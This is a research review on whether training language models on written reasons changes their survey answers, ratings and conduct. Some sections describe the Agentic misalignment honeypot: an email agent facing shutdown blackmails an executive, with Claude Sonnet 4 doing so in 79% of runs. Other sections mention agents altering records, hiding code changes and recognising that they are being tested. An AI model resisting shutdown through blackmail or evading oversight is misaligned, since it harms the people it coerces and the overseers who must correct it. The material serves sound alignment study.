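After training only on stories, Llama gave invalid answers to 72% of the questions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and Gemma to 83%. When the training data also included survey answers, neither model gave invalid answers. Training on prose alone seems to have weakened the models' ability to pick an option, and including bare answers preserved it. A model trained only on candidates' comments might have the same difficulty with a yes-or-no questionnaire, and a low score would then be weak evidence of its stance. The damage depends on the test, however,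 since Llama gave fewer invalid answers on the offensiveness datasets after training on stories than before.

### A story about a norm and a reason for an answer

People taking the survey say whether they agree that making their parents proud has been one of their main goals in life. A rationale explains why someone would choose a particular answer. An invented rationale for agreeing might be that parents give up a great deal for their children, who owe them something in return.

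In one of the British stories, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting him and asks whether she should leave by a certain time. The explanation that comes with each story is also a rationale, but it supports a judgement about the character's behaviour. The survey answers and the stories are separate training examples, so no survey answer is paired with a reason for it. Adding stories is closer to adding new questions about the same culture than to adding rationales to the existing questions.

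This may be why the stories helped Llama. Both the stories and judgements about whether a post is offensive concern how people should behave towards one another. A survey answer about parents is much less relevant to judging offensiveness. The political equivalent would be training a model on accounts of how socialists and conservatives live, then testing it on questions about manners. Any improvement would come from new information, and would be poor evidence of whether reasons for a survey answer change the side a model takes in an essay.

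The stories also contain more text than the Wikipedia articles, about 390,000 tokens across the ten cultures compared with about 87,000, so their larger effect on Llama could partly reflect their length. Length can't explain everything, because the models with both additions had the most text and lower C-DIST scores than those with stories alone. Adilazuarda and colleagues could have tested whether the content mattered by swapping the stories between cultures, for example by training the Korean adapter on Korean survey answers and an equal amount of text from the Turkish stories. If it had then done just as well on Korean posts, the Korean norms in the stories could not have been the cause of their effect.

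## Random words in place of explanations

Shah and colleagues at Amazon replaced explanations with random words, a more drastic test than swapping stories between cultures. Their models rated conversations rather than answering opinion questions, but the experiment directly tests whether rationales help because of their content.

### Learning to rate conversations

The models rated each reply on whether it sounded like a person (naturalness), covered everything the user asked about (comprehensiveness), and stuck to what the user wanted (on-topic). Shah and colleagues took conversations from six datasets. Three contain people talking to chatbots: Chatbot Arena, and the preferred and the rejected conversations from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. The other three contain people talking to people: Amazon product questions, a question-answering dataset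 called CoQA, and film dialogue.

None of these datasets came with explanations, so language models wrote them. Three models scored each conversation using four prompts, which used a 1–4 or 1–5 scale, with or without examples. This gave 12 scores and 12 explanations for each quality. The researchers averaged the scores and had one of the models, Mixtral 8x7B, merge the explanations into one. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 10,000 conversations from each dataset, with and without the explanations, and tested it on another 5,000.

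They also tested the models on a "golden" set of 500 conversations that two human experts had rated identically. On this set, the averaged scores had a mean squared error of 0.031 for naturalness. Every fine-tuned model had a lower error, between 0.012 and 0.025, even though it was trained on scores of the same kind. Perhaps training smoothed out some of the noise in the scores, or the later tests may have compared the models with the averaged scores instead of the experts' ratings.

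### The gain from explanations

Shah and colleagues report a lower test loss with explanations for all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. The loss covered only the score, so writing a good explanation did not in itself lower it.

The squared errors after one pass through the data are nearly as consistent. The researchers trained models on each of the six datasets and on a mixture of them, then tested each model on all six and the golden set. That makes 147 comparisons between training with and without explanations. Explanations reduced the error in 141 of them, made no difference in one and increased it in five. The paper's text mentions only one of these five increases. Three of the five occurred when a model trained on something else was tested on film dialogue, and none occurred when a model was tested on the dataset it was trained on. The tie is for naturalness on CoQA, where the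 average absolute error was slightly higher with explanations (0.095 compared with 0.089).

The gain is small in absolute terms. The size of the errors suggests that the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If so, explanations reduced the mixed model's average error on naturalness from about 0.31 to 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

### Short explanations that open with the verdict

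Shah and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting explanations of more than 150 words to various lengths. Keeping only the first 25 to 50 words gave performance comparable to the full text. *Show Me How It's Done*, an earlier study of explanations in fine-tuning, found that detailed explanations helped small models most, while larger ones gained almost as much from an explanation of any length.

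The first 25 words of Shah and colleagues' explanations tend to contain the verdict. An explanation might call the response unnatural before mentioning its repetitive phrasing. A shortened explanation may therefore do little more than restate the score. Keeping the last 25 words instead would have shown whether the reasons help without the verdict.

Another of their results suggests the same thing. They tried explanations of how confident the rater was, for example that the rater was highly confident a response was unnatural because its issues were obvious and severe. These explanations give the verdict but hardly any reasons, yet they helped about as much as ordinary ones. Using both kinds together was no better.

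### The random-word control

For the control, Shah and colleagues used the mixed dataset and the naturalness ratings. They replaced each explanation with words drawn at random from one of three sources: a dictionary, the vocabulary of all the explanations, or the vocabulary of explanations that went with the same score. They left function words such as "the" out of the last two. They also made versions in which a word's frequency in the explanations determined how often it was drawn.

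The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, across the golden set and the six datasets. The last column shows each replacement's improvement as a share of the improvement from real explanations.

| Text added to the score | Average error | Lowest and highest | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 16.0–19.4 | 0% |
| Dictionary words | 16.8 | 12.8–20.2 | 21% |
| Words from all explanations | 15.4 | 11.8–18.4 | 45% |
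| Words from explanations with the same score | 15.0 | 12.5–17.4 | 53% |
| Words from all explanations, weighted by frequency | 16.0 | 14.1–18.3 | 35% |
| Words from explanations with the same score, weighted by frequency | 15.9 | 13.4–18.4 | 37% |
| Real explanations | 12.4 | 11.3–13.9 | 100% |

Real explanations did best on every test. All four kinds of random words taken from explanations also beat training on the score alone on every test. Dictionary words were less reliable and gave no improvement on Chatbot Arena, CoQA or film dialogue.

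On the golden set, unweighted words from all explanations scored 11.8, and real explanations scored 11.7. The closeness is probably luck, since the weighted version of the same vocabulary scored 14.1. Shah and colleagues give a single figure for each condition and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Why nonsense might help

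Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as regularization, meaning that they discourage the model from fitting accidental details of its training examples. A model trained only on scores can start to memorise them. If it also has to predict other text, the same weights must serve both tasks, which may make memorising harder. Their loss curves support this. Without explanations, the test loss often started to rise after the first pass through the data, while with explanations it stayed stable.

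But the errors in the table come from models trained on each conversation only once, which leaves little room for memorising. Noise can help when a model is trained on the same data many times. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, replacing 15% of tokens with random ones gave the best result of any single method, but that result came at the 28th pass.

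The extra text might instead work like a lower learning rate. It makes the score a smaller part of the loss, so each update may push the model less hard towards that particular score. Training on scores alone with a lower learning rate would test this, but the published settings list only one rate. In either case, dictionary words should help about as much as any other text, and they achieved only a fifth of the gain. (They are also almost impossible to predict, so they may have disrupted training enough to hide some of the benefit.)

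The gain could also come from leakage, since the words in an explanation can reveal its score even in random order. For example, "robotic" suggests a low rating for naturalness. But words drawn from all the explanations, which have no connection to the particular score, still achieved 45% of the gain, and drawing only from explanations with the same score raised this only to 53%. That restriction may not have changed the words much, because a single explanation praising a reply for not being robotic would put "robotic" on the list for high scores. Weighting the words by frequency should have made the lists more distinct, but same-score words then achieved 37% of the gain, barely more than the 35% for words from all explanations. So leakage seems to explain little of the gain.

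That leaves about half the gain to real explanations. These have grammar, a verdict and reasons that fit the conversation, all of which the random words lack, so the control can't show which of them matters. Shah and colleagues also found that models trained with explanations were less certain in their later layers and more certain in the final one, which they interpret as more thorough deliberation. A simpler interpretation is that a model trained to produce only scores can settle on a number early, while one that also writes prose has to keep more words as candidates.

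### Scrambled words before and after the answer

Shah and colleagues don't state whether their models gave the score before or after the explanation. An earlier experiment suggests that the score came first. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models on commonsense questions with rationales from a larger model. They scrambled the word order within each rationale, so each question kept the words of its own rationale. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models and three sets of questions.

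| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 72.0% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar in meaning to it | 64.8% |

Scrambling the rationales did almost no harm when they came after the answer, but it ruined the models' performance when they came before. A model trained with the scrambled rationale first has to write scrambled text before it can answer. Shah and colleagues' models performed well when trained on random words, which would be surprising if they had to write those words before every score.

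The last row is evidence against both regularization and simple leakage, since adding 15 words related to the answer brought no improvement. When Wadhwa and colleagues kept the 15 words of each rationale that most influenced a trained model's answer, the models did as well as with full rationales. The useful words connected the question to its answer, such as "strength", "throw" and "faster" in a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder pitches a baseball faster. This suggests that the content of a rationale matters a good deal even when it isn't written in sentences. However, some rationales, and the words selected from them, also repeated the answer letter, which may have strengthened the choice directly.

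### Reasons that belong to another question

Scrambling destroys an explanation's sentences but keeps its content. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tried the opposite with OpenAI's GPT-3 by moving well-written explanations to the wrong examples. They were studying whether explanations stop a model from learning shortcuts. In one set-up, every offensive post in the training data mentioned a username and no harmless post did, so a model could classify the posts by looking for usernames and ignoring everything else. The explanation came before the answer.

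Across four tasks with shortcuts of this kind, explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points. Without a shortcut in the data, they lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4 points on three tasks and raised it by 0.8 on the other. Ludan and colleagues then took the two tasks where explanations had helped most and replaced each example's explanation with one from another example with the same answer. The real explanations had raised accuracy on these tasks by 10.25 points, and the swapped ones raised it by 2.85. The swapped explanations still fitted the answer and read like normal prose, so most of the benefit must have come from reasons that fitted the example.

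Survey data can also contain shortcuts, such as the words of restraint in Nie and colleagues' conformity statements. A rationale could direct a model to the value itself, but this benefit may depend on the amount of data. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) found in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that training on rationales can make models less dependent on shortcuts when data are scarce, but tends to make them more dependent when data are plentiful.

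Relevant reasons don't always work better than irrelevant ones. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training text included the steps of a search algorithm before each solution. Models trained on steps from a different maze did about as well as models trained on the right steps, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that, of three question-answering datasets, incorrect reasoning worked best on one, correct reasoning on another and no reasoning on the third.

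Even accurate reasons can lead a model to a wrong prediction. In the dementia study, Su and colleagues looked at 119 people whom their best label-only model classified correctly and their best rationale-first model did not. Of these, 77 did not develop dementia, but the rationale-first model predicted it from weak signs such as smoking and a high body mass index. These signs are reasonable to cite in an explanation, but many people who don't develop dementia have them too. Political arguments have a similar weakness. Both sides of a welfare debate can appeal to fairness, so a model that learns to write about fairness hasn't necessarily learned which side to take.

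### Ratings and opinions

Real reasons might add more to opinion training than they did to ratings, because the evidence for a rating is already in the conversation being rated. If a conversation sounds robotic, for example, an explanation only has to cite the repeated phrases. Nothing in a question about government assistance favours more or less of it, so the rationale has to supply the facts and values.

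Random words would probably also reveal more about the stance behind an answer. Arguments for public assistance contain words like "hardship" and "dignity", while arguments against it contain words like "dependency" and "taxpayers". Even in random order, such words could teach a model which side goes with an answer. A control using words from the same side's arguments would then remove the reasoning but leave much of the stance.

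The amount of data also differs. Shah and colleagues had 10,000 different conversations for each model, while the Swiss digital twins learned from 48 questions over many passes. Memorising is a much bigger risk with so few questions, so any regularising effect could be larger for the twins. But extra text doesn't always help. The Columbia team's synthetic reasons, placed before the answer, didn't improve overall accuracy on opinion questions.

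Finally, Shah and colleagues measured only scores, so their results cover a model's choices but not its free writing. Their control would also be hard to use with essays, because a model trained to produce strings of random words might do the same when asked for an essay. Ludan and colleagues' swap avoids this problem, because a model trained on coherent arguments from other questions should still write readable essays, and a researcher could score which side they take.

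## Reasons written into the response

Anthropic has tested how written reasons affect a model's conduct, rather than its ratings or survey answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on responses that only show good conduct with training on responses that also explain the reasons for it, to find out which makes good conduct spread to situations outside the training data. In the most striking experiment, the researchers trained a model on written advice and tested what it did when it had to act.

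Kutasov and colleagues use "the model's reasoning" to mean the explanation a user would read in the response, which is the same kind of text as a rationale beside a survey answer. For all the datasets in this comparison, they turned off extended thinking, a mode in which Claude writes a separate reasoning trace before responding.

### A harmful act as the only way to a goal

The test builds on Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, an AI agent called Alex handles a fictional company's email, with instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that an executive named Kyle plans to shut Alex down that afternoon and replace it with a system with different goals. They also show that Kyle is having an affair.

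The researchers ruled out honest alternatives by having the emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board cannot be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with the plan. Blackmail therefore looks like the only way for Alex to keep pursuing its goal. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail in 79% of runs.

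Kutasov and colleagues call such scenarios honeypots. They define the misalignment rate as how often the model takes the harmful option, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 22% before they trained it further.

### From 22% to about 1%

The researchers first trained on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI could reach a goal unethically, and responded to them. Another model filtered out the responses that pursued the goal unethically. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of correct conduct (30 million tokens) lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%.

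Next, the researchers collected responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only the responses in which Claude behaved correctly. These responses discussed ethics and values more often, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

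In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude explains why it shouldn't be the one to pick a threshold, asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests faster ways to get approval.

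Claude wrote this advice in stages. It drafted a user's question based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and then revised the question. It answered the question under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Kutasov and colleagues also tried leaving out each of the two rewriting steps.

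| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct conduct, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, explicit ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypots, explicit ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the questions | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

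The advice matched the larger honeypot set with about 1/28 as much text. The difference in the number of examples is probably smaller, because a honeypot transcript averages about 3,000 tokens and the power-grid conversation has roughly 1,200. If that conversation is typical of the advice, the comparison is between about 2,500 pieces of advice and 28,000 honeypots.

### What changed along with the reasons

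Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the honeypot responses that led to 15% also included reasons. In a published example, an AI that assesses damage to boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system and refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The study therefore compares a little ethical reasoning with a lot of it, and tests nothing equivalent to a bare survey answer.

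The extra instruction also changed more than the amount of reasoning. In an example written under it, the AI refuses to falsify performance data and plans to document the situation, object to the unfair criteria and go through proper channels. These plans are also conduct, and a model could learn them without learning why they are right. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, describes the responses as rewritten to include deliberation, which suggests that only the reasons were new. According to the full version, Claude generated the responses under the extra instruction, so their tone, quality and proposed actions could also differ.

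Another explanation comes from how supervised fine-tuning works. Responses generated without the instruction were the model's usual output, so the model already gave them a fairly high probability, the loss was low, and there was little to learn. With the instruction, the model produced text it would not normally have written. Training on that text without the instruction teaches the model to behave as if the instruction were always there, which could lower the misalignment rate even if the explanations themselves did nothing.

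Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the better datasets' advantage didn't come from having more examples. The datasets could still differ in the length and tone of the responses and in the actions they propose. They may also differ in their scenarios. The filter discarded transcripts in which the model gave in to temptation, and without the extra instruction these probably came from the most tempting situations. With the instruction, the model would have resisted in more of those situations, so more of them would have stayed in the training data.

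Removing the final rewriting step from the advice pipeline also presumably left rationales in the data, since the unrevised answers were still advice written under an instruction to follow the constitution. Training on them left the rate at 19%, hardly better than no training. This is good evidence that the content or quality of a response matters, and evidence against the idea that any plausible reasons will do. It can't show whether the rewriting helped by improving the reasons or by changing what Claude advised.

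### The same advice for different reasons

A cleaner test would keep the advice fixed and change only the reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) came closer to this in a small-scale follow-up in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,500 answers to everyday questions involving animals, such as whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider. One set of answers recommends moving the spider outdoors because it might be able to suffer. A "stripped" set makes the same recommendation on the practical grounds that spiders control pests and moving them avoids a mess.

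GPT-4.1 scored the models' responses to 200 new prompts, including creative writing and role play, from 0 to 5 for concern about animal welfare. The model trained on moral reasons scored higher than both the untrained model and a model trained on the same recommendations without the reasons. The reasons therefore likely caused the difference between the two trained models.

However, the score measures how much concern a response expresses, and training on the moral reasons taught the model to express concern. The stripped model might have recommended sparing the spider just as often. The political equivalent would be to train two models to favour government assistance, one with rationales about compassion and the other with rationales about saving money later, and then score their essays for compassion. A difference in scores would show that reasons carry over into free writing, but not which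 model supports assistance more strongly.

De la Fuente and Conmy's simplest experiment avoids this problem by counting something visible. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 maths problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, then checked how often the model boxed its answers to other requests, such as for gift ideas or technical help.

| Sentence added to the start of each training response | Boxed answers outside maths |
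|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| The model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| This is one question from a larger set of problems | 62.5% |
| The model always puts its full effort into every question | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

The most effective sentence states a rule without giving a reason for it, so the experiment tests announcing a behaviour more than explaining it. Still, the result without loss on the box shows that a model can learn a behaviour almost entirely through the words that announce it, much as a rationale-first example can teach a stance through the argument before the letter. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that starting a response with the announcement made the model more likely to box the answer, apparently because it stays consistent with what it has just written.

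Something similar may have happened with Claude. After training on advice, it responded to the blackmail scenario by listing five options, rejecting blackmail as manipulative and unethical, and accepting the shutdown. The training may have changed what the model is inclined to do, or it may have taught the model to write out ethical considerations that lead it away from blackmail. Making the model act without any discussion would help distinguish these explanations.

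The best of the irrelevant sentences achieved 62% of the gain from the announcement, and de la Fuente and Conmy don't know why. They suspect that mentioning a set of problems may itself encourage a formatted answer. Shah and colleagues' random words also achieved up to about half the gain from real explanations. The instructions that Kutasov and colleagues list all concern values or conduct, so their results don't show how much an irrelevant addition would have helped.

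The results also depend on which model writes the reasons. In the animal experiment, reasons that GPT-4.1 rewrote produced more concern for animals than reasons that Qwen rewrote itself, but they lowered Qwen's accuracy more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Opinion studies that use rationales from a larger model may have the same trade-off.

### Conduct outside the honeypots

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment for many kinds of misbehaviour. They report that training on honeypot scenarios close to the test did not reduce misalignment on such held-out measures, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The larger honeypot set apparently contained a lot of explicit ethical reasoning, so the kind of situation in the training data seems to have mattered at least as much as the presence of reasons.

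A model might also score well on honeypots because it recognises them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a model trained on similar scenarios, in which internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content responded more strongly to those scenarios as training progressed. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested could make it misbehave more, though still no more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that this awareness accounts for part of the improvement on certain tests. Advice conversations give a model less practice at spotting honeypots, so the 1% rate after advice training is more convincing than the same rate after honeypot training.

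In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to give full results for these scenarios because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the shorter 2026 post, however, Anthropic counts Haiku 4.5 as the start of an unbroken run of perfect scores.

The published scenarios have since become too easy to reveal differences between models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that four newer models committed no harmful acts in 48 runs of the blackmail and espionage scenarios. In other simulations, Anthropic has found agents altering records and hiding code changes.

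### Refusing blackmail and taking a side

Almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, and Claude had evidently learned this before the new training. In one response from the blackmail test, the model acknowledges that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then goes ahead because it puts its instructions first. In this case, a written reason only has to get the model to act on a value it already recognises. People agree far less about whether the government should spend more on people in need. A model can recognise the value of both generosity and self-reliance, so the training has to change which one it puts first.

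A model's earlier training may also make it harder to teach the model a political stance. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes a passage from Claude's constitution under which Claude should not, by default, share personal opinions on contested topics such as abortion, although it may discuss the arguments. Ethical reasons in a honeypot transcript reinforce what Anthropic had already trained Claude to do, but rationales for one side of the abortion debate would conflict with that training. The model might learn the arguments and still decline to take a side.

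The misalignment rate is also weak evidence of the model's opinions. A model can avoid blackmail by accepting the shutdown, by objecting through proper channels or by doing nothing. Two models could both score 0% and still write opposing essays on whether companies should be allowed to shut down AI systems at will. Kutasov and colleagues asked models open-ended questions about their values and beliefs, but they did so in experiments where they had taught those values through explanatory documents before fine-tuning.

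## Reasons taught before the choices

A developer can put the reasons for a model's answers in separate documents, train the model on those first, and then fine-tune it on answers that don't include the reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). A model spec is a document like Claude's constitution. Midtraining comes between pretraining, when a model learns from ordinary text, and fine-tuning.

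Teaching the reasons before the choices removes two problems that complicated the opinion studies. The answers are identical whatever the reasons are, so a long rationale can't shrink the answer's share of the loss. The model also doesn't have to write an argument before it chooses, so its own argument can't lead it to the wrong answer.

### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec based the preferences on affordability, the other on attachment to America. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents discussing the first spec, and another copy on documents discussing the second. They then trained both copies on general instruction data, which also taught them that they were Llama, Meta's assistant. Finally, they gave both copies the same training on cheese preferences.

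The released preference data contain 5,129 short exchanges. A user typically asks whether the model likes a cheese and tells it not to explain, and the target answer is a short sentence such as "Yeah, I like cream cheese." This is bare-answer fine-tuning with sentences instead of letters as the answers. The cheese lists cover six cheeses common in America and six disliked European ones, according to Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), who reuse the lists in *It's Just a Small Weapon*.

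The documents look like ordinary web pages and office paperwork. The pro-America set in the *Model Spec Midtraining* data collection has 6,400 of them, including product reviews, surveys, podcast transcripts and staff guidelines, all about Llama and cheese. In one, Llama reviews a Monterey Jack from a family-owned creamery in California.

| Theme of the pro-America documents | Number |
|---|---|
| What makes a cheese American | 1,600 |
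| How Llama communicates its preferences | 1,400 |
| Llama's nationalistic philosophy | 1,400 |
| American cheeses it likes | 1,200 |
| Foreign cheeses it dislikes | 800 |

The documents give reasons, and some also show Llama defending its preferences in conversation, which gives the model practice at arguing for them in prose.

After training both models on the same sentences about cheese, Li and colleagues tested them on subjects unrelated to food. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion. The America model endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

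The score is how often a model shows a preference or takes a position that fits the value, averaged over four training runs. It doesn't measure how well the model would defend those positions in an essay.

### Why the choices leave the value open

Li and colleagues designed the experiment around an ambiguity. Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie might like cheap food, American food, or just cream cheese. All three explanations fit the training data equally well, but they imply different opinions on art or trade policy.

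Bayes' rule shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't help. For a learner choosing between the two values:

odds after the cheese data = odds before × p(cheese answers | affordability) / p(cheese answers | America)

If both values predict the same cheese answers, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many answers there are. The documents come before the cheese data, so if they raise the odds of affordability from 1:1 to 9:1, the odds will still be 9:1 afterwards. Training a language model isn't literally this calculation, but the fine-tuning data still can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same answers.

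A person's choices can show which of two values matters more to them if the values favor different options. Someone who picks a cheap imported feta over an expensive Vermont cheddar probably cares more about price than about buying American. Survey answers can also leave the motive unclear. A voter who opposes a trade agreement may want to protect local jobs or the environment, and those motives lead to different answers about subsidies for a coal mine. A model could learn from a written reason which motive to apply to the subsidies, even if the survey never asked about coal.

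An older experiment with game-playing agents showed this effect more cleanly. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for finding the odd one out among several objects. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture.

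Agents trained without explanations mostly chose objects by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents also had to predict a short explanation that always named the same feature, such as texture, and they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. The reward never favoured one feature over another, and the agents received no explanations during the test, so the explanations in training must have changed which feature they learned to choose by. This task is much narrower than forming an opinion, because the right feature was always one of three.

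### Whether the documents did the work alone

To test whether the 1,400 documents about Llama's nationalism could make a model pro-American without the cheese answers, Li and colleagues used models trained on only the documents and the general instruction data. These models generalised less well than models that were also trained on the cheese answers.

The researchers also tested documents in which the value and the cheese preference merely appeared together. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, this wasn't enough, and the documents had to explain that the preference resulted from the value. If exposure to patriotic text were the whole cause, this explanation shouldn't have mattered.

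A later replication makes the answer less certain. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models as closely as the published materials allowed. They trained each with affordability documents, America documents or neither, and then with or without the cheese answers. To find out whether documents and answers do more together than separately, they calculated an interaction:

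interaction = score with both − score with answers only − score with documents only + score with neither

Suppose a model takes the pro-America side 50% of the time without the answers or the documents, 55% with only the answers, 65% with only the documents and 80% with both. The answers alone add 5 points and the documents alone add 15, so the total would be 70% if these effects simply added. The other 10 points are the interaction. The table gives the results in percentage points.

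| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

The twelve interactions average about 6 points. Six are clearly above zero, Gemma's for America is marginal, and the other five could be chance. Llama, the model family in the original experiment, has the strongest result for America and none for affordability. OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo were more pro-American after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese data.

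Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent at this scale. They trained each version only once, so some of the variation between models may be noise. If the documents alone had already pushed a model close to 100%, an interaction could also add little. Still, much of the apparent effect of reasons on how models interpreted cheese preferences probably came from the documents teaching the value directly.

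That would still be a useful result for opinion training, because text about a value would have changed a model's positions on other subjects. But it would be more like training on Swiss candidates' comments than adding a reason to a survey answer.

### Answers that contradict the reasons

The Bayesian argument also implies that documents can fail if even a few answers fit one motive and not the other. The fraction is then no longer 1, and the answers can outweigh whatever the documents taught. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules.

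Researchers trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that included documents about clerks motivated by either a charter or profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter called for. The assignment made up about 2% of each example, so this was close to bare-answer training. When the charter later called for a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

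Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with assignments that went against the motive in the documents. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

In conversation, however, the charter model's responses hardly changed. They discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, and were about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. Training on the bare answers had changed the model's choices, but its statements about its values still matched the documents, so a researcher who read only those statements would have missed the change.

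Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence on choices, even without contradictory examples. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control after supervised training, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments. A version that reasoned first often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues aren't sure whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

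The trading world is fictional and has simple rules. Most of the results come from a single training run. Political documents would also compete with views the model already has. Other evidence suggests that documents can lose their influence during later training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well, including their reasons for not behaving badly. They trained another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly.

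The two copies differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but the differences tended to disappear with further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. In simulated agent tasks, neither copy was distinguishable on average from a model trained without the documents. The documents were stories about other AIs, and the later training contained no examples of the behaviour in them, so OpenAI's result shows a limit on what documents can do by themselves and doesn't contradict the cheese experiment.

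### Conduct with and without written reasoning

Li and colleagues also applied their method to the kind of blackmail test described in the previous section. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. It draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

Li and colleagues started with two Qwen models that already worked as assistants. They trained the models on the documents, and then on single-turn conversations that demonstrated the spec, with or without written reasoning before each response. None of these conversations involved an agent carrying out a task.

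Baines and colleagues re-measured the released models and found that the demonstrations for the best ones included written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of test runs with a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
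| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The documents had a very large effect on Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 most of the effect came from the demonstrations. When Baines and colleagues measured the documents' contribution for Qwen3 again, it fell from seven points to about three.

The result most relevant to rationales is that, on both models, documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning beat demonstrations with reasoning and no documents. Teaching the reasons beforehand was more effective than writing them into every response. But the models trained on documents also had far more text to learn from, and that text discussed the same temptation the test used. A model that has learned why it should accept being replaced doesn't have to extend the idea far to accept a replacement. The political equivalent would be to explain a party's case for public assistance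 and then test the model on public assistance.

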